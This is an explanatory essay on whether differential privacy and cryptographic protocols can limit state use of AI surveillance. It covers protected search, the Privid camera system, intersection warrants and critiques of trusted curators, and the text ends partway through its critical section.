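# Can Formal Privacy Guarantees Constrain State Use of AI Surveillance?

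## What a formal privacy guarantee promises

Suppose a government holds camera footage, phone location records and administrative files on its entire population, and has AI systems that can search all of it. A formal privacy guarantee would set a mathematical limit on how much anything the government computes from these records could reveal about any one person. Computer scientists have studied such guarantees for two decades, mostly so that statistical agencies can publish figures without exposing the people behind them. Whether one could also restrain a state that watches its population depends a good deal on what the limit applies to.

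Differential privacy is the best-known formal privacy guarantee. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues define it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017), the journal version of a paper they presented in 2006. The United States Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect the 2020 census, but an order of June 2026 bars it from new census products.

Formal privacy guarantees address the risk that published statistics, even a very small table, will reveal facts about individuals when combined with other information. *The Philosophy of Differential Privacy* (Bowen and Garfinkel, 2021) gives the example of an agency that reports that a city block has three residents, with a median age of 30 and an average age of 44. A month later, the local newspaper prints a photograph of the city's oldest person, who lives on that block and has just turned 80. With one resident aged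 80 and another aged 30, the third must be 22 for the average to be 44. The agency named nobody and could not have foreseen the photograph.

### The definition

Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), most of them Census Bureau scientists, explain differential privacy in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* using the example of Jessie, a 52-year-old woman. Suppose the Bureau publishes the number of 52-year-old women in her area. The count is 523 with Jessie's record in the data, but it would have been 522 if the Bureau had first replaced her record with that of a 60-year-old man. What 523 reveals about Jessie depends on what the reader already knows, and no agency can list everything its readers know. Differential privacy avoids this problem by making the algorithm random, so that 522, 523 and nearby numbers are possible results in both cases, and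 by limiting how much their probabilities may differ between the two cases.

Formally, a randomised algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

D is the data with Jessie's real record in it, and D′ is the same data with another record in her place. M is the whole procedure that turns raw data into output, including the noise. S can be any outcome, such as "the published count is above 520". The probabilities come only from M's random choices, so the inequality holds whatever the population looks like and whoever reads the output. The constant e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets how strict the guarantee is. Because D and D′ can trade places, the ratio of the two probabilities must lie between e^−ε and e^ε. At ε = 0 the probabilities are equal, so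 privacy is perfect and the output carries no information about anyone. At ε = 0.1 they may differ by about a tenth, at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 10 by a factor of about 22,000.

A limit on the ratio of two probabilities can protect people where a limit on their difference would not. Suppose an algorithm picks one person at random from a million and publishes that person's full record. Replacing Jessie's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most one in a million, so a limit on the difference would allow the algorithm, even though it exposes somebody every time it runs. A limit on the ratio rules it out, because the output "Jessie's record" is possible with her data and impossible without it. Even so, practitioners often accept looser variants, in which the limit may fail with some very small probability, because these allow less noise.

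The inequality limits how much the algorithm's output can raise an observer's confidence in a fact about one person. Suppose an observer knows every record except Jessie's, which is the worst case, and thinks there is a 1% chance that she attended a certain meeting, or odds of 1 to 99. Whatever the algorithm publishes is at most e^ε times as likely if she attended as if she didn't, so by Bayes' rule the odds can grow by at most that factor. At ε = 1, they can rise to 2.7 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. The table gives the maximum for other starting probabilities.

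| Belief before the release | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

These figures are upper limits, and an actual release may shift the observer's belief much less. Still, the right-hand columns show that calling a release "differentially private" tells a reader little unless ε is also given. Near and Darais (2023) report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. They add that many real systems use values up to 20, where the protection is sometimes real and sometimes not. Their paper, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, was a draft of federal guidance that NIST, the US standards institute, finalised in March 2025. The value of ε does not follow from the mathematics. Dwork and colleagues described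 it from the start as a parameter "chosen by policy", and there was a separate dispute over who chose it for the 2020 census.

How strict a given ε is depends on how the two datasets differ. Some definitions change one person's record, as here, and others remove it. As Dwork and colleagues point out, a change amounts to one removal plus one addition, so a guarantee stated for removal can be half as strict against a change. Under the removal version at ε = 1, the general ceiling for the observer who began at 1% is about 6.9%.

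### Adding noise, and adding up the losses

The standard method for a count is to add one random number to the true answer. One person's data can change a count by at most 1, and Dwork and colleagues call this maximum change the sensitivity of the query. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its density at y is proportional to e^(−ε|y|), so its scale is 1/ε and its standard deviation is about 1.4/ε.

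The probability density of publishing a number t is proportional to e^(−ε|t−523|) if the true count is 523, and to e^(−ε|t−522|) if it is 522. The distances from t to 523 and to 522 never differ by more than 1, so the ratio of the densities never exceeds e^ε for any t, as the guarantee requires. If one person can change the answer to a query by more than 1, the noise must grow in proportion.

At ε = 1, the published count falls within 3 of the truth about 95% of the time, and at ε = 0.1, within 30. Population size does not affect the noise. A count of five million receives the same amount as a count of five, so large totals are almost exact and very small ones are unreliable.

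Every further answer costs something. Suppose a curator, the body that holds the raw data, runs one algorithm with parameter ε₁ and then another with ε₂ on the same records. Changing Jessie's data can multiply the probability of the combined result by at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂, which is e^(ε₁+ε₂). The losses therefore add, a rule that goes by the name of composition: ten analyses at 0.1 each, in an example from Near and Darais, come to a total of 1. A curator who fixes the total in advance has a privacy budget, and should stop answering once the budget is gone. Without that stop the noise would be worth nothing, since anyone could put the same question a thousand times and average the replies. (Tighter accounting than plain addition exists for long series of releases.)

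One useful exception is that the losses do not add when the curator counts groups that do not overlap, such as residents by county, because each person is in only one group. Bowen and Garfinkel warn that this exception no longer holds once one person can fall into several groups. Camera data is a clear case, because a single walk across a city puts the walker into the counts of dozens of cameras.

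Later advances in analysis do not weaken a differential privacy guarantee, because any computation on a differentially private output yields a result with the same ε or less. A stronger AI model ten years from now, supplied with every other dataset, could not extract more of what is specific to Jessie's record than the original bound allows. Deleting names gives no comparable assurance, since it fails as soon as someone finds a second file to match against the first.

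### The unit of privacy

The definition refers to datasets that differ in "one person's data", and engineers can choose what that phrase means. What the guarantee covers is called the unit of privacy. It might be everything a person ever contributes, one day of their data, or a single event such as a purchase or an appearance on camera.

Near and Darais illustrate the difference with a coffee stand that sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to the same customer. If the unit of privacy is a single purchase, an observer cannot tell whether this customer bought 610 or 611 lattes, but may well be able to tell whether the customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200, which is what a person would want to keep private. Near and Darais consider the unit in many ways more important to real privacy than ε, and recommend the whole person as the default unit.

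A smaller unit of privacy is tempting because it makes the statistics more accurate. OpenDP, an open-source project for differential privacy software, gives the example of taxi records in which one person may take up to ten trips. At the same ε, protecting each trip instead of each person requires only a tenth as much noise for the same statistics.

For surveillance data the gap can be enormous. Suppose an agency guarantees ε = 0.1 for each appearance on camera, and a commuter passes the same camera on 250 working days in a year. Hiding her routine would require covering a change in all 250 appearances, and the guarantee limits ε for that change only to 250 × 0.1 = 25. At ε = 25, an observer who initially gave the routine a one-in-a-million chance could become practically certain of it without any breach of the stated guarantee. A guarantee for each day does somewhat better, but it protects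 only what a person did on one day and leaves her daily and weekly habits exposed, such as where she sleeps, works and worships.

Apple, for example, collects data from Safari users to learn on which websites they mute videos that play automatically. *Ted is writing things*, a blog that lists real deployments, gives this feature an ε of 16 per user per day, converted from Apple's documented guarantee, which is per data collection event. By simple addition, a week of use could come to 112, though Apple also shuffles the reports and strips some identifying details, which presumably lowers the true figure. *Topics in Privacy, Data Privacy and Differential Privacy* (Bailie, 2025) breaks any guarantee of this family into five choices, labelled who, where, what, how and how much, and the number that officials and companies announce covers only the last.

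### Who sees the raw data

In the central model, the curator collects everyone's true data, runs the private algorithm on it and releases only the noisy result. The Census Bureau works this way. The guarantee protects people from those who read the output, but not from the curator, who sees all the true data. *Models Matter* (2024) lists three dangers: the curator may be untrustworthy, hackers may get in, and insiders may misuse the data they can reach.

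In the local model, each person randomises their own data before anyone collects it. The oldest technique of this kind, randomised response, dates from the 1960s. *Differential privacy* (Freiberger, 2024) describes a survey of 100 people about illegal drugs. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" on heads regardless of the truth, and answers honestly on tails, so no single "yes" proves drug use. If 60 people say yes, about 50 did so because of the coin, which leaves about 10 honest admissions among the 50 or so who tossed tails, or about 20%.

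In this version, however, a "no" is always honest, so the method does not meet the definition above. To fix this, a respondent who gets heads tosses again and answers yes or no according to the second toss. Drug users then say yes with probability 3/4 and everyone else with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

Answering this way makes the estimate less accurate. If a million people do so, the estimated number of drug users has a standard deviation of about 870. If a trusted curator instead counted the true answers and added Laplace noise at the same ε, the standard deviation would be about 1.3. An error of 870 in a million is tolerable when the trait is common, but much less so when it is rare or when statisticians want figures for each neighbourhood.

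The local model also requires a way to add randomness before the state receives the data. Software on a phone can scramble a report before sending it, but a person walking past a street camera can't scramble what it records. The camera could in principle do the scrambling, but the public would then have to trust whoever built and runs it. For most of what a state collects by watching people, the realistic arrangement is therefore the central model with the state as curator.

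### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy does not prevent conclusions about groups, or about individuals as members of groups. The standard illustration is the American Cancer Prevention Study, which, as Kifer and colleagues recount it, followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972 and conclusively tied smoking to cancer. An insurer can use that result to charge more to a chain smoker born in 1990. Her data cannot have leaked from the study, because she was born after it ended. Even if she had been old enough to take part, the insurer would have reached the same conclusion with or without her data. The definition compares what an observer learns from a release that used her data with what the observer would have learned without it, and here the two match. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, grant that such a smoker may be harmed, but hold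 that nobody has leaked her information.

Not everyone accepts that line. Kifer and colleagues call it a mistake to treat every unwelcome inference as a breach, and for a statistical agency they seem clearly right, because a rule against learning about groups would be a rule against statistics. Cummings and Sarathy (2024), in *Centering Policy and Practice*, describe a dispute over census tables that let people infer a person's race from their surname. Advocates of differential privacy see no violation, since the link between surnames and race is public knowledge about a population. Others answer that someone has still inferred a sensitive fact about a particular person, and that what people disclose about themselves also exposes those who resemble them. The disagreement matters more when a police ministry is using the statistics. A model that has learned from a million other people which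 travel patterns go with attending protests will flag a newcomer just as readily if the newcomer's own records were not in the training data.

The guarantee does not limit collection either. An agency can record everything about everyone, indefinitely, and still publish outputs at an ε of 0.01. Near and Darais tell organisations to gather as little as they can even when they use differential privacy, because differential privacy does not require them to. The guarantee also does not cover other releases from the same records. If the agency publishes exact figures alongside the noisy ones, or a thief copies the database, it does not protect people against what those disclosures reveal.

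People easily confuse this technique with secure computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result together without showing one another their data. A phone company and a tax office could use secure computation to count the people with undeclared income who travelled abroad last month, without either seeing the other's files. The inputs stay hidden, but the answer is exact, and exact answers can be revealing. Dwork and Roth give the example of a Mr. X whom everyone knows to be in a medical database. One query counts the people in it who have the sickle cell trait, and another counts the people not named X who have it. The difference between the two answers shows whether Mr. X has the trait, even if the inputs are flawlessly encrypted.

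The two techniques work well together in theory. Several bodies can jointly compute an answer with the noise already in it, so none of them has to act as the trusted curator. Near and Darais found in a 2023 survey of the field that secure computation was usually several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary processing, though it was improving quickly.

### Three uses of surveillance data

A state can use surveillance records in three different ways: to count people, to learn patterns, and to find or follow named individuals.

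Differential privacy was made to answer counting questions, such as how many people crossed the main square on Tuesday or how many phones left a district after a flood. The answers hardly depend on any one person. An error of a few people does not harm a planner's work, and a well-chosen unit of privacy hides each passer-by's presence in the data.

Learning patterns means using many people's records to fit a model that predicts something about others, such as who is likely to commit benefit fraud. If engineers train the model with differential privacy, it depends very little on any one person in the training data, which protects those people from having their details extracted from it. But this does not limit what an official may do by running the model on somebody, because the prediction applies a conclusion about a group to one of its members.

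Finding and following named people is different because a useful answer has to depend on one person's data. Suppose an officer asks whether a certain woman was in the square on Tuesday. The true count is 0 or 1, and the system adds Laplace noise at ε = 1. An officer who starts out thinking either answer equally likely, and takes any reply above one half as a yes, will be right about 70% of the time. At ε = 0.1 the figure is 52%, barely better than chance. No police force would want a tool this unreliable, and raising ε enough to make it reliable would remove the woman's protection.

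One archive of footage can serve all of these purposes. A ministry could publish daily visitor counts for the square at ε = 0.1. The guarantee on those counts would still hold if, on the same afternoon, the ministry ran a face search over the raw recordings for everyone who stood near the speaker's platform.

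## The view that limits can be built into the surveillance itself

Some computer scientists believe that a state can search everyone's records for suspects and still give provable protection to the people it is not looking for. They propose that the police change how they search, and they have built and timed several of their methods. Ordinary differential privacy is inadequate for such searches.

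### Why ordinary differential privacy cannot pick out suspects

Suppose an agency runs an algorithm over the records of 300 million people and gets back a list of names. Take one of those people and imagine two versions of her record. One looks like a terrorist's, and the other looks like anybody's. The two datasets differ in one person's data, so the definition applies. If p is the probability that her name appears on the list when her record looks guilty, and q the probability when it looks innocent, then

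p ≤ e^ε × q

An agency that wants to flag 90% of the guilty and only 0.01% of the innocent must be 9,000 times as likely to flag a guilty person as an innocent one, so ε must be at least ln(9,000), or about 9.1. At that value, the guarantee protects hardly anyone. The list would also be poor. In a population of 300 million that includes 3,000 terrorists, the agency would flag 2,700 terrorists and about 30,000 innocent people, so about one name in twelve would be right.

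A stricter ε makes the list much worse. The same inequality also limits the chances of being left off the list, so 1 − q can be at most e^ε × (1 − p). The table combines the two limits and gives the fewest innocent people an agency must flag to catch 90% of the guilty.

| ε | Innocent people flagged, at least | Out of 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 218 million |
| 5 | 0.6% | 1.8 million |
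| 9.1 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 16 | 0.00001% | 30 |

Better AI would not help, because the limit applies to every algorithm that meets the definition. A guarantee that applies equally to everyone is incompatible with a search meant to treat a few people differently.

### A guarantee for everyone except the targets

In *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (2016), Kearns, Roth and colleagues respond by dropping the requirement that everyone gets the guarantee. They divide the population into a targeted group, such as terrorists or carriers of a dangerous infection, and a protected group of everyone else. The private data in their model is the list of people each person has phoned, emailed or met. The agency starts out knowing one or a few targets. It can find out whether anyone else is a target only by investigating them, for instance by reading their messages. Investigations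 are expensive, so the agency has a budget for them, which ideally covers about as many investigations as there are targets and far fewer than there are people.

The new guarantee, protected differential privacy, keeps the e^ε inequality but changes which networks it compares. In the ordinary version for networks, two networks are neighbours if they differ only in one person's contacts. Kearns and colleagues add the conditions that this person is protected and that the same people are protected, and the same people are targets, in both networks. The algorithm may therefore reveal anything about who is a target and which targets know each other. The guarantee still limits what it reveals about a protected person's contacts, even if one of those contacts is a terrorist.

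This avoids the flagging calculation, because guilt no longer varies between neighbouring networks. The final list contains only people whom an investigation has confirmed as targets, so no innocent person appears on it. But the search still produces false alarms, people whom the agency investigates in secret and then clears.

The search is a modified form of contact chaining. In ordinary contact chaining, analysts start from a known suspect, look at everyone who has been in touch with him (one hop), then at everyone who has been in touch with those people (two hops), and so on. The modified search alternates between two stages.

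The search begins inside a cell, a group of targets linked to one another by direct contact. The agency investigates the contacts of the known target, starting with those who have the most links to targets already found. Whenever a contact turns out to be a target, the agency adds that person's contacts to the queue. It has identified the whole cell once it has investigated every contact of every target found. This stage adds no noise and causes no privacy loss, because the list of names depends only on who the targets are and which of them know each other. Changing an innocent person's contacts may change whom the agency investigates, but not who ends up on the list.

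To find a second cell, the agency has to investigate people who are not targets. It gives everyone it has not yet investigated a score, called a statistic of proximity, that measures how close they are to the known targets. In the experiments, the score was the number of contacts a person shared with the known targets. The agency adds Laplace noise to every score, ranks people by the noisy scores, and investigates them from the top down until it finds a new target. Then it returns to the first stage.

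The noise protects people who connect two cells. Suppose a pharmacist serves one member of each of two cells that have no other link. In a search without noise, her contacts could push the member of the second cell up the ranking, and if he were arrested soon after the first group, a well-informed observer could infer that somebody like her connects them. Rewiring her contacts can change a target's score by at most 1, so noise of scale 1/ε is enough to obscure her influence. The privacy losses add up as usual, but only over new cells, so the total loss from finding k cells is (k − 1) × ε, however many people the agency investigates and however many targets it finds.

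Kearns and colleagues tested the search on two real networks, one of 956,043 scientists linked by joint papers and one of 235,710 film actors linked by joint appearances. Neither network contains a known set of targets, so the researchers created one by simulating an infection. The infection spread from one person along the links with a fixed probability for several rounds. A random share of the infected then became immune, which split those still infected into separate groups that lay close together. The researchers used noise of scale 20, which gives an ε of 0.05 for each new cell, and compared 200 runs of the noisy search with an exact search on the same network.

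They report detailed results for the actors and say those for the scientists were similar. When one cell was much larger than the others, the noisy search found almost as many targets as the exact one for the same number of investigations. The average "risk multiplier", their name for e^ε over the whole search, levelled off at about 1.17, which corresponds to roughly three new cells. The noisy search fell further behind when the cells were more equal in size. When all the cells were small, both methods found few targets, and the noisy one found only slightly fewer. In some runs the noise helped by leading to a cell that the exact search had missed. The risk multiplier stayed below 2 throughout, so an observer who thought some fact about a protected person's contacts had a 1% chance of being true could not have raised that estimate above 2% from the search results.

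That guarantee is strong, and it only slightly reduces the number of targets found. But the researchers designed the infection so that the cells would lie near one another, which ought to favor a search by proximity. Simulated infections among film actors can't show whether real conspirators cluster in the same way. The paper's supplement also describes a version that may give up when it finds nobody. This version needs four times as much noise for the same ε, partly because the moment it gives up can reveal information.

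Kearns and colleagues openly assume that the agency holds the entire contact network in raw form. They treat bulk collection as a fact of current practice, citing a National Academies study that found no technical substitute for it. Their design therefore offers no protection from the agency itself. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway raises this objection to trusted curators in general.

The investigations must also leave no visible trace. Secretly intercepting emails or testing a stored blood sample would meet this condition, but interviewing someone's family and colleagues would not. The interviews would reveal who was chosen for investigation, and that choice depends on private contacts.

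A stronger formal privacy guarantee can mean more spying. The supplement describes a trivial algorithm that achieves ε = 0 by investigating every person in the country and publishing the names of the targets. The list then doesn't depend on anyone's contacts, so the guarantee is perfect even though the state has investigated everyone. The paper calls this kind of harm intrusion and presents its method as a way to trade intrusion against privacy. Most people's protection from being spied on therefore comes from the investigation budget, which is not part of the privacy guarantee.

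The model also assumes that investigations never make mistakes and that a person's status is fixed and separate from the private data. Kearns and colleagues leave open what happens when status depends on the data. This is a serious gap for AI surveillance, because a system that scores people as suspicious from their travel and messages bases their status on that data. An agency also could not simply add noise to whatever search it already runs. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that the approach excludes some common search algorithms by design.

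### A guarantee for camera footage

The best-developed proposal for cameras is Privid (Cangialosi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022), a system for a city that owns a camera network and wants to let others learn from the footage. Health officials might want to know how many people wear masks, and a transport department where to put a cycle lane. The city does not trust these analysts, some of whom may want to follow a particular person. Cangialosi and colleagues note that many cities have banned the automated analysis of public video, and they offer Privid as an alternative to either banning analysis or handing over the footage.

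The usual safeguard, finding faces and blurring them, fails if the software misses a face in a single frame or an analyst recognises someone by a bag, a bicycle or a way of walking. Privid defines what it protects by time on camera, so it does not have to find anyone. The video owner chooses a duration ρ (rho) and a number K, and the system gives an ε guarantee to anything that appears at most K times, for at most ρ seconds each time. If a man carrying a bag is visible for 30 seconds before he enters a building and for 10 seconds when he leaves, ρ = 30 and K = 2 cover both him and the bag.

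The owner needs to know only how long people tend to stay in view, which imperfect software can estimate. An earlier version of the paper, *Privid* (2021), describes a test on ten minutes of video from a city street. Detection software missed 76% of the people and vehicles, yet it estimated the longest stay at 354 seconds, above the true figure of 270. Overestimating is safe because it leads the owner to protect more than necessary.

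An analyst's query runs in the following way:

1. Privid cuts the video into short chunks, say of five seconds.
2. It runs the analyst's own program, which can include any AI model, on each chunk separately. The program may return only a fixed number of rows of data per chunk, such as the colour and speed of each car. It cannot carry anything over from one chunk to the next, and it must answer within a fixed time so that delays cannot serve as a signal.
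3. It combines the rows into a count, a sum or an average.
4. It adds Laplace noise and gives the analyst only the noisy result.

Nobody has to trust or even understand the analyst's AI model, because the structure of the query limits how much one person can affect the answer. If the video is split into five-second chunks, someone who is visible for 30 seconds can appear in at most seven chunks, and someone who is visible twice for that long can appear in at most 14. If the program may return ten rows per chunk, that second person can affect at most 140 rows, even if the analyst wrote the program to change its output as much as possible whenever it detects her. At ε = 1, hiding 140 rows takes noise with a standard deviation of about 200. That much noise would not matter in a monthly count of several hundred thousand cars, but it would make the count for a quiet hour useless.

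Across a range of public videos and queries, Cangialosi and colleagues found that Privid increased error by 1% to 21% compared with a system without privacy protection. Part of this accuracy comes from letting the owner mask regions of the picture, such as a bench where people linger, or divide the picture into separate regions. Either step reduces how much one person can affect the result.

Protection weakens gradually for anyone who exceeds the chosen limits. For a man who enters the building daily, *Privid* gives a guarantee of ε for whether he came on a particular day, but a weaker one of 7ε for whether he came at all that week. A shop's staff, who are in view for eight hours a day, would have little protection under limits that suit its customers. The same is presumably true of someone who sells newspapers under a street camera.

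Privid covers only surveillance used for counting. Cangialosi and colleagues exclude searches for a stolen car or a missing child, and in IEEE Spectrum's *Protecting Privacy in Surveillance Video While Mining It for Data*, Cangialosi suggests that the answer for those cases may be good policies instead of technology. Still, much of what city departments want from cameras is counts, and Privid would provide those without giving the departments any video.

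### Searches that need several keys

For the searches that Privid leaves out, cryptographers have designed protocols that give the agency an exact answer and prevent it from reading anything else. *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) proposed "intersection warrants", and *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) made them faster and extended the idea to contact chaining.

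The main example Segal and colleagues give is the High Country Bandits case. The FBI obtained records of about 150,000 phones that had been near at least one of three banks when it was robbed. Only one phone had been near all three, and its owner was one of the robbers. But the FBI also had the numbers of nearly 150,000 innocent people, and Segal and colleagues note that nobody outside the FBI knows whether it kept the numbers, shared them or investigated any of those people further.

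Under an intersection warrant, a repository holds the tower records only in encrypted form, and reading any record requires the keys of several agencies. The encryption is randomised, so the same phone number looks different every time it occurs and nobody can match entries between lists. Once the agencies agree on a search, each in turn replaces its layer of this encryption with a different kind, which always turns the same number into the same code. After the last agency has done this, the codes can be compared but still not read. The agencies then find the codes that occur on every list and together decrypt only those.

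Before that final step, the agencies can see how many phones match. If the search returns 4,000 phones when everyone expected one or two, any single agency can delete its temporary key, and the phone numbers stay hidden until the agencies agree on a narrower warrant. With three agencies and 150,000 records, the improved version took 10.5 minutes and the original almost two hours, though neither delay would matter much in an investigation that lasts days.

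Contact chaining needs a more complex protocol, because each phone company has records only of its own customers' calls. A warrant names a target phone, a maximum number of hops and a cap on contacts. The cap keeps a widely called number, such as a popular pizzeria's, from linking many unrelated people to the suspect. The agencies send the target's number to his phone company. The company returns that number encrypted under the agencies' keys, along with his contacts' numbers, each encrypted so that only that contact's phone company can read it. The agencies forward the encrypted contact numbers to those companies and repeat the process for each further hop.

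The agencies get a set of encrypted numbers that none of them can read alone, and they can use the set as one of the lists in an intersection. Each company learns which of its customers the search has reached, so it can keep an independent record of how widely the agencies are searching.

If people have 30 contacts on average, a three-hop search reaches 27,000 people. Segal and colleagues tested searches on a Slovak social network with 1.6 million users, which they divided among four imaginary phone companies. A search that reached about 27,000 users took just under two minutes, and one that returned nearly 150,000 encrypted numbers took 10.4 minutes.

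These designs are a kind of secure computation. They guarantee that the agencies learn nothing about people who do not match, apart from what the result implies. Their answers are exact, so the flagging calculation does not apply to them, but they do not protect someone who matches by accident. A courier whose round took him past all three banks would appear in the result along with the robber.

Split keys also restrain the agency itself, whereas the noisy search of Kearns and colleagues lets the agency see everything and hides innocent people's contacts only from those who see the arrests. In principle a state could use both by computing the noisy ranking on encrypted records, though it is unclear how much this would slow the search.

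### Counting the people caught by accident

The same kind of cryptography can be used to measure existing surveillance. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a warrant. When those foreigners exchange messages with Americans, the agencies collect those messages too and can later search them. For more than a decade, members of Congress have asked how many Americans this affects. In 2017 the Director of National Intelligence answered that an estimate was "infeasible", because analysts would have to work out who each person was, which would be a further intrusion. He added that he would welcome advice from anyone who knew how to do it.

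*Estimating Incidental Collection in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2022) proposes a protocol for estimating how many of the messages an agency collects involve people in the United States. The agency often doesn't know where the users of the email addresses in its intercepts live. Email companies know roughly where their users are, but the agency and the companies may not show each other their lists of addresses. Under the protocol, the agency disguises each address with a secret key and attaches an encrypted count of the messages it has collected. The companies then process the disguised table one after another, each adding information from its own list of users in the United States. The agency can decrypt an entry only if its address was on at least one company's list.

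The last company shuffles the table before returning it, so the agency learns how many entries open but not which addresses they represent. The agency then adds up the encrypted message counts, and all the participants together decrypt only the total. The output is the number of addresses used in the United States that appear in the intercepts and the number of intercepted communications that involve them.

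The result would be an estimate, because the method counts addresses instead of people, misses Americans who live abroad, and relies on the agency and the companies to enter honest data. Kulshrestha and Mayer also point out that the totals might reveal something about individual users, and that adding noise would make the output differentially private. They consulted former senior intelligence officials while developing the method, but no part of the government endorsed it. In an undated post, *The NSA Promised a Public Estimate of Section 702 Surveillance*, the campaign group Restore the Fourth complains that the estimate has still not appeared. Officials gave a technical reason for refusing to produce one, but on the published evidence that reason no longer holds.

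### Who has to refuse

Every one of these limits depends on somebody refusing to do something that the equipment would otherwise allow.

| Design | What it hides, and from whom | Who must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy contact chaining | Innocent people's contacts, from anyone who sees the list of targets | The agency, which must not search the raw network by other means or let its investigations show |
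| Privid | Short appearances on camera, from analysts | The camera owner, who must not hand over the footage |
| Intersection warrants | Phones that do not match, from the agencies | At least one agency, which must not decrypt when a warrant is too broad |
| Contact chaining with split keys | The suspect's wider circle, from the agencies | At least one agency, and every phone company, which must not pass records on privately |
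| Count of Americans in intercepts | Intercepts from the companies, and users' locations from the agency | The companies, which must not pool their data with the agency |

In the first two designs, the protection depends entirely on the body that holds the data. Split keys are harder to abuse because all the agencies must agree, and Segal and colleagues suggest using three agencies to match the three branches of government. They concede that if all the agencies conspire, the public has no more protection than it has today. Their proof also assumes that every participant follows the protocol, even if some try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Kulshrestha and Mayer's basic protocol withstands a cheating agency, or companies that conspire with each other. They also describe an extension that protects against an agency and companies acting together, as long as one participant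 stays out.

Feigenbaum and Ford, in *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, reply to colleagues who find all this naive. One objection is that a compliant court could set the limit on a warrant so high that it allows the agencies to decrypt everything. Feigenbaum and Ford accept this as a fair description of how surveillance works now, but not of how it has to work. Courts have already thrown out some evidence from warrantless electronic searches, and agencies may come to want tools whose results will stand up at trial. (Related proposals would have agencies prove cryptographically that they had kept to a warrant.)

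Feigenbaum and Ford find it harder to dismiss a worry they call "function drag", a term they credit to Paul Syverson. Phone and internet networks may one day be able to run without producing records of who contacts whom. If the police have a respectable way to search such records, they will have a better argument for keeping networks that produce them. Feigenbaum and Ford call this a reasonable concern but still support their approach, because voters will keep demanding that governments catch criminals, and agencies now do it by collecting readable data in bulk. They propose a social contract, which they say they would sign if the agencies would. Cryptographers would supply the tools, and agencies would work under public laws, with open-source software and keys that are verifiably divided.

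### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) presents the case for building limits into surveillance in its most general form. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can learn what, when they can learn it, and what they may do with it. The idea is much older than computers. A secret ballot lets the public learn how many votes each candidate received while keeping each person's vote private. A sniffer dog can show that a suitcase contains no bomb without revealing what else is in it.

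According to Trask and colleagues, the apparent conflict between privacy and useful information comes largely from three practical problems. Whoever receives a piece of information can copy it and use it for something else. Information comes in bundles, so a police officer who needs to know whether one suspect was in the square has to watch a video of everyone who was there. And an overseer appointed to prevent abuse also has to see the data, and so could abuse it too.

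They think that cryptography can largely remove the bundling and oversight problems. If the police can use encrypted records to check whether a phone was near all three banks, they do not need the bundle, and no trusted official has to look through it for them. They say the copying problem can never truly be solved, although it matters less when there is less to copy. As the tools improve, an agency's claim that it needs all the data to get its answer would become less convincing. This is perhaps the most useful part of the argument for someone who wants to restrain a state, because a legislature could ask, for each programme, whether the agency needs the records or only the result.

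Trask and colleagues list what a complete system would need. The parties who compute must not see the inputs, which split keys achieve. The result must not expose the inputs, which is the purpose of differential privacy. Participants must be able to check that the data is genuine and that the computation was the agreed one, and somebody must control who can change the rules. None of the surveillance designs above meets all these requirements, and Trask and colleagues expect working systems to combine technical and institutional parts. They do not address what the rules should be, so a government could build a system that meets every requirement but whose rules let the secret police learn who attends a certain church.

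Section 702 would be a natural place to try a split key. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the FBI searched the stored messages for Americans' information 7,413 times in 2025, up from 5,518 in 2024 but far below the more than 57,000 searches in 2023. That is about twenty searches a day, few enough for an independent body to hold a second key and approve or refuse each one. The obvious candidate is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress set up to oversee such programmes, but it now has only one member.

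## The view that these guarantees protect the wrong party

Some critics accept the mathematics of formal privacy guarantees but think it defends people against the wrong party. Phillip Rogaway gave an early statement of this view in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), which accompanied a lecture to fellow cryptographers two years after Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance by the US government. Rogaway told his colleagues that their field had failed to protect ordinary people. He argued that every cryptographic design favours somebody because it determines who can learn what, and he thought differential privacy mostly favours whoever owns the database.

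### The owner of the database

The usual model treats the curator as the good party and the people who query the database as the adversary. Rogaway thinks this is backwards. The model implies that it is acceptable for a powerful body to hold huge amounts of data about everyone, as long as it blurs its answers in the right way. Past breaches suggest to him that the main threat comes from the database's owner, and from anyone who obtains the whole database through theft or a secret government programme.

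He also objects that the definition counts harm one person at a time, although a loss of privacy can damage whole communities. The definition also rests on the assumption that the data serves some public good, so hardly anyone mentions the alternative of collecting less data or none. He weighs the benefits of differential privacy against two drawbacks, which are that corporations gain another means of "whitewash" and that policy-makers come to believe "crypto-magic" protects people from misuse of their data.

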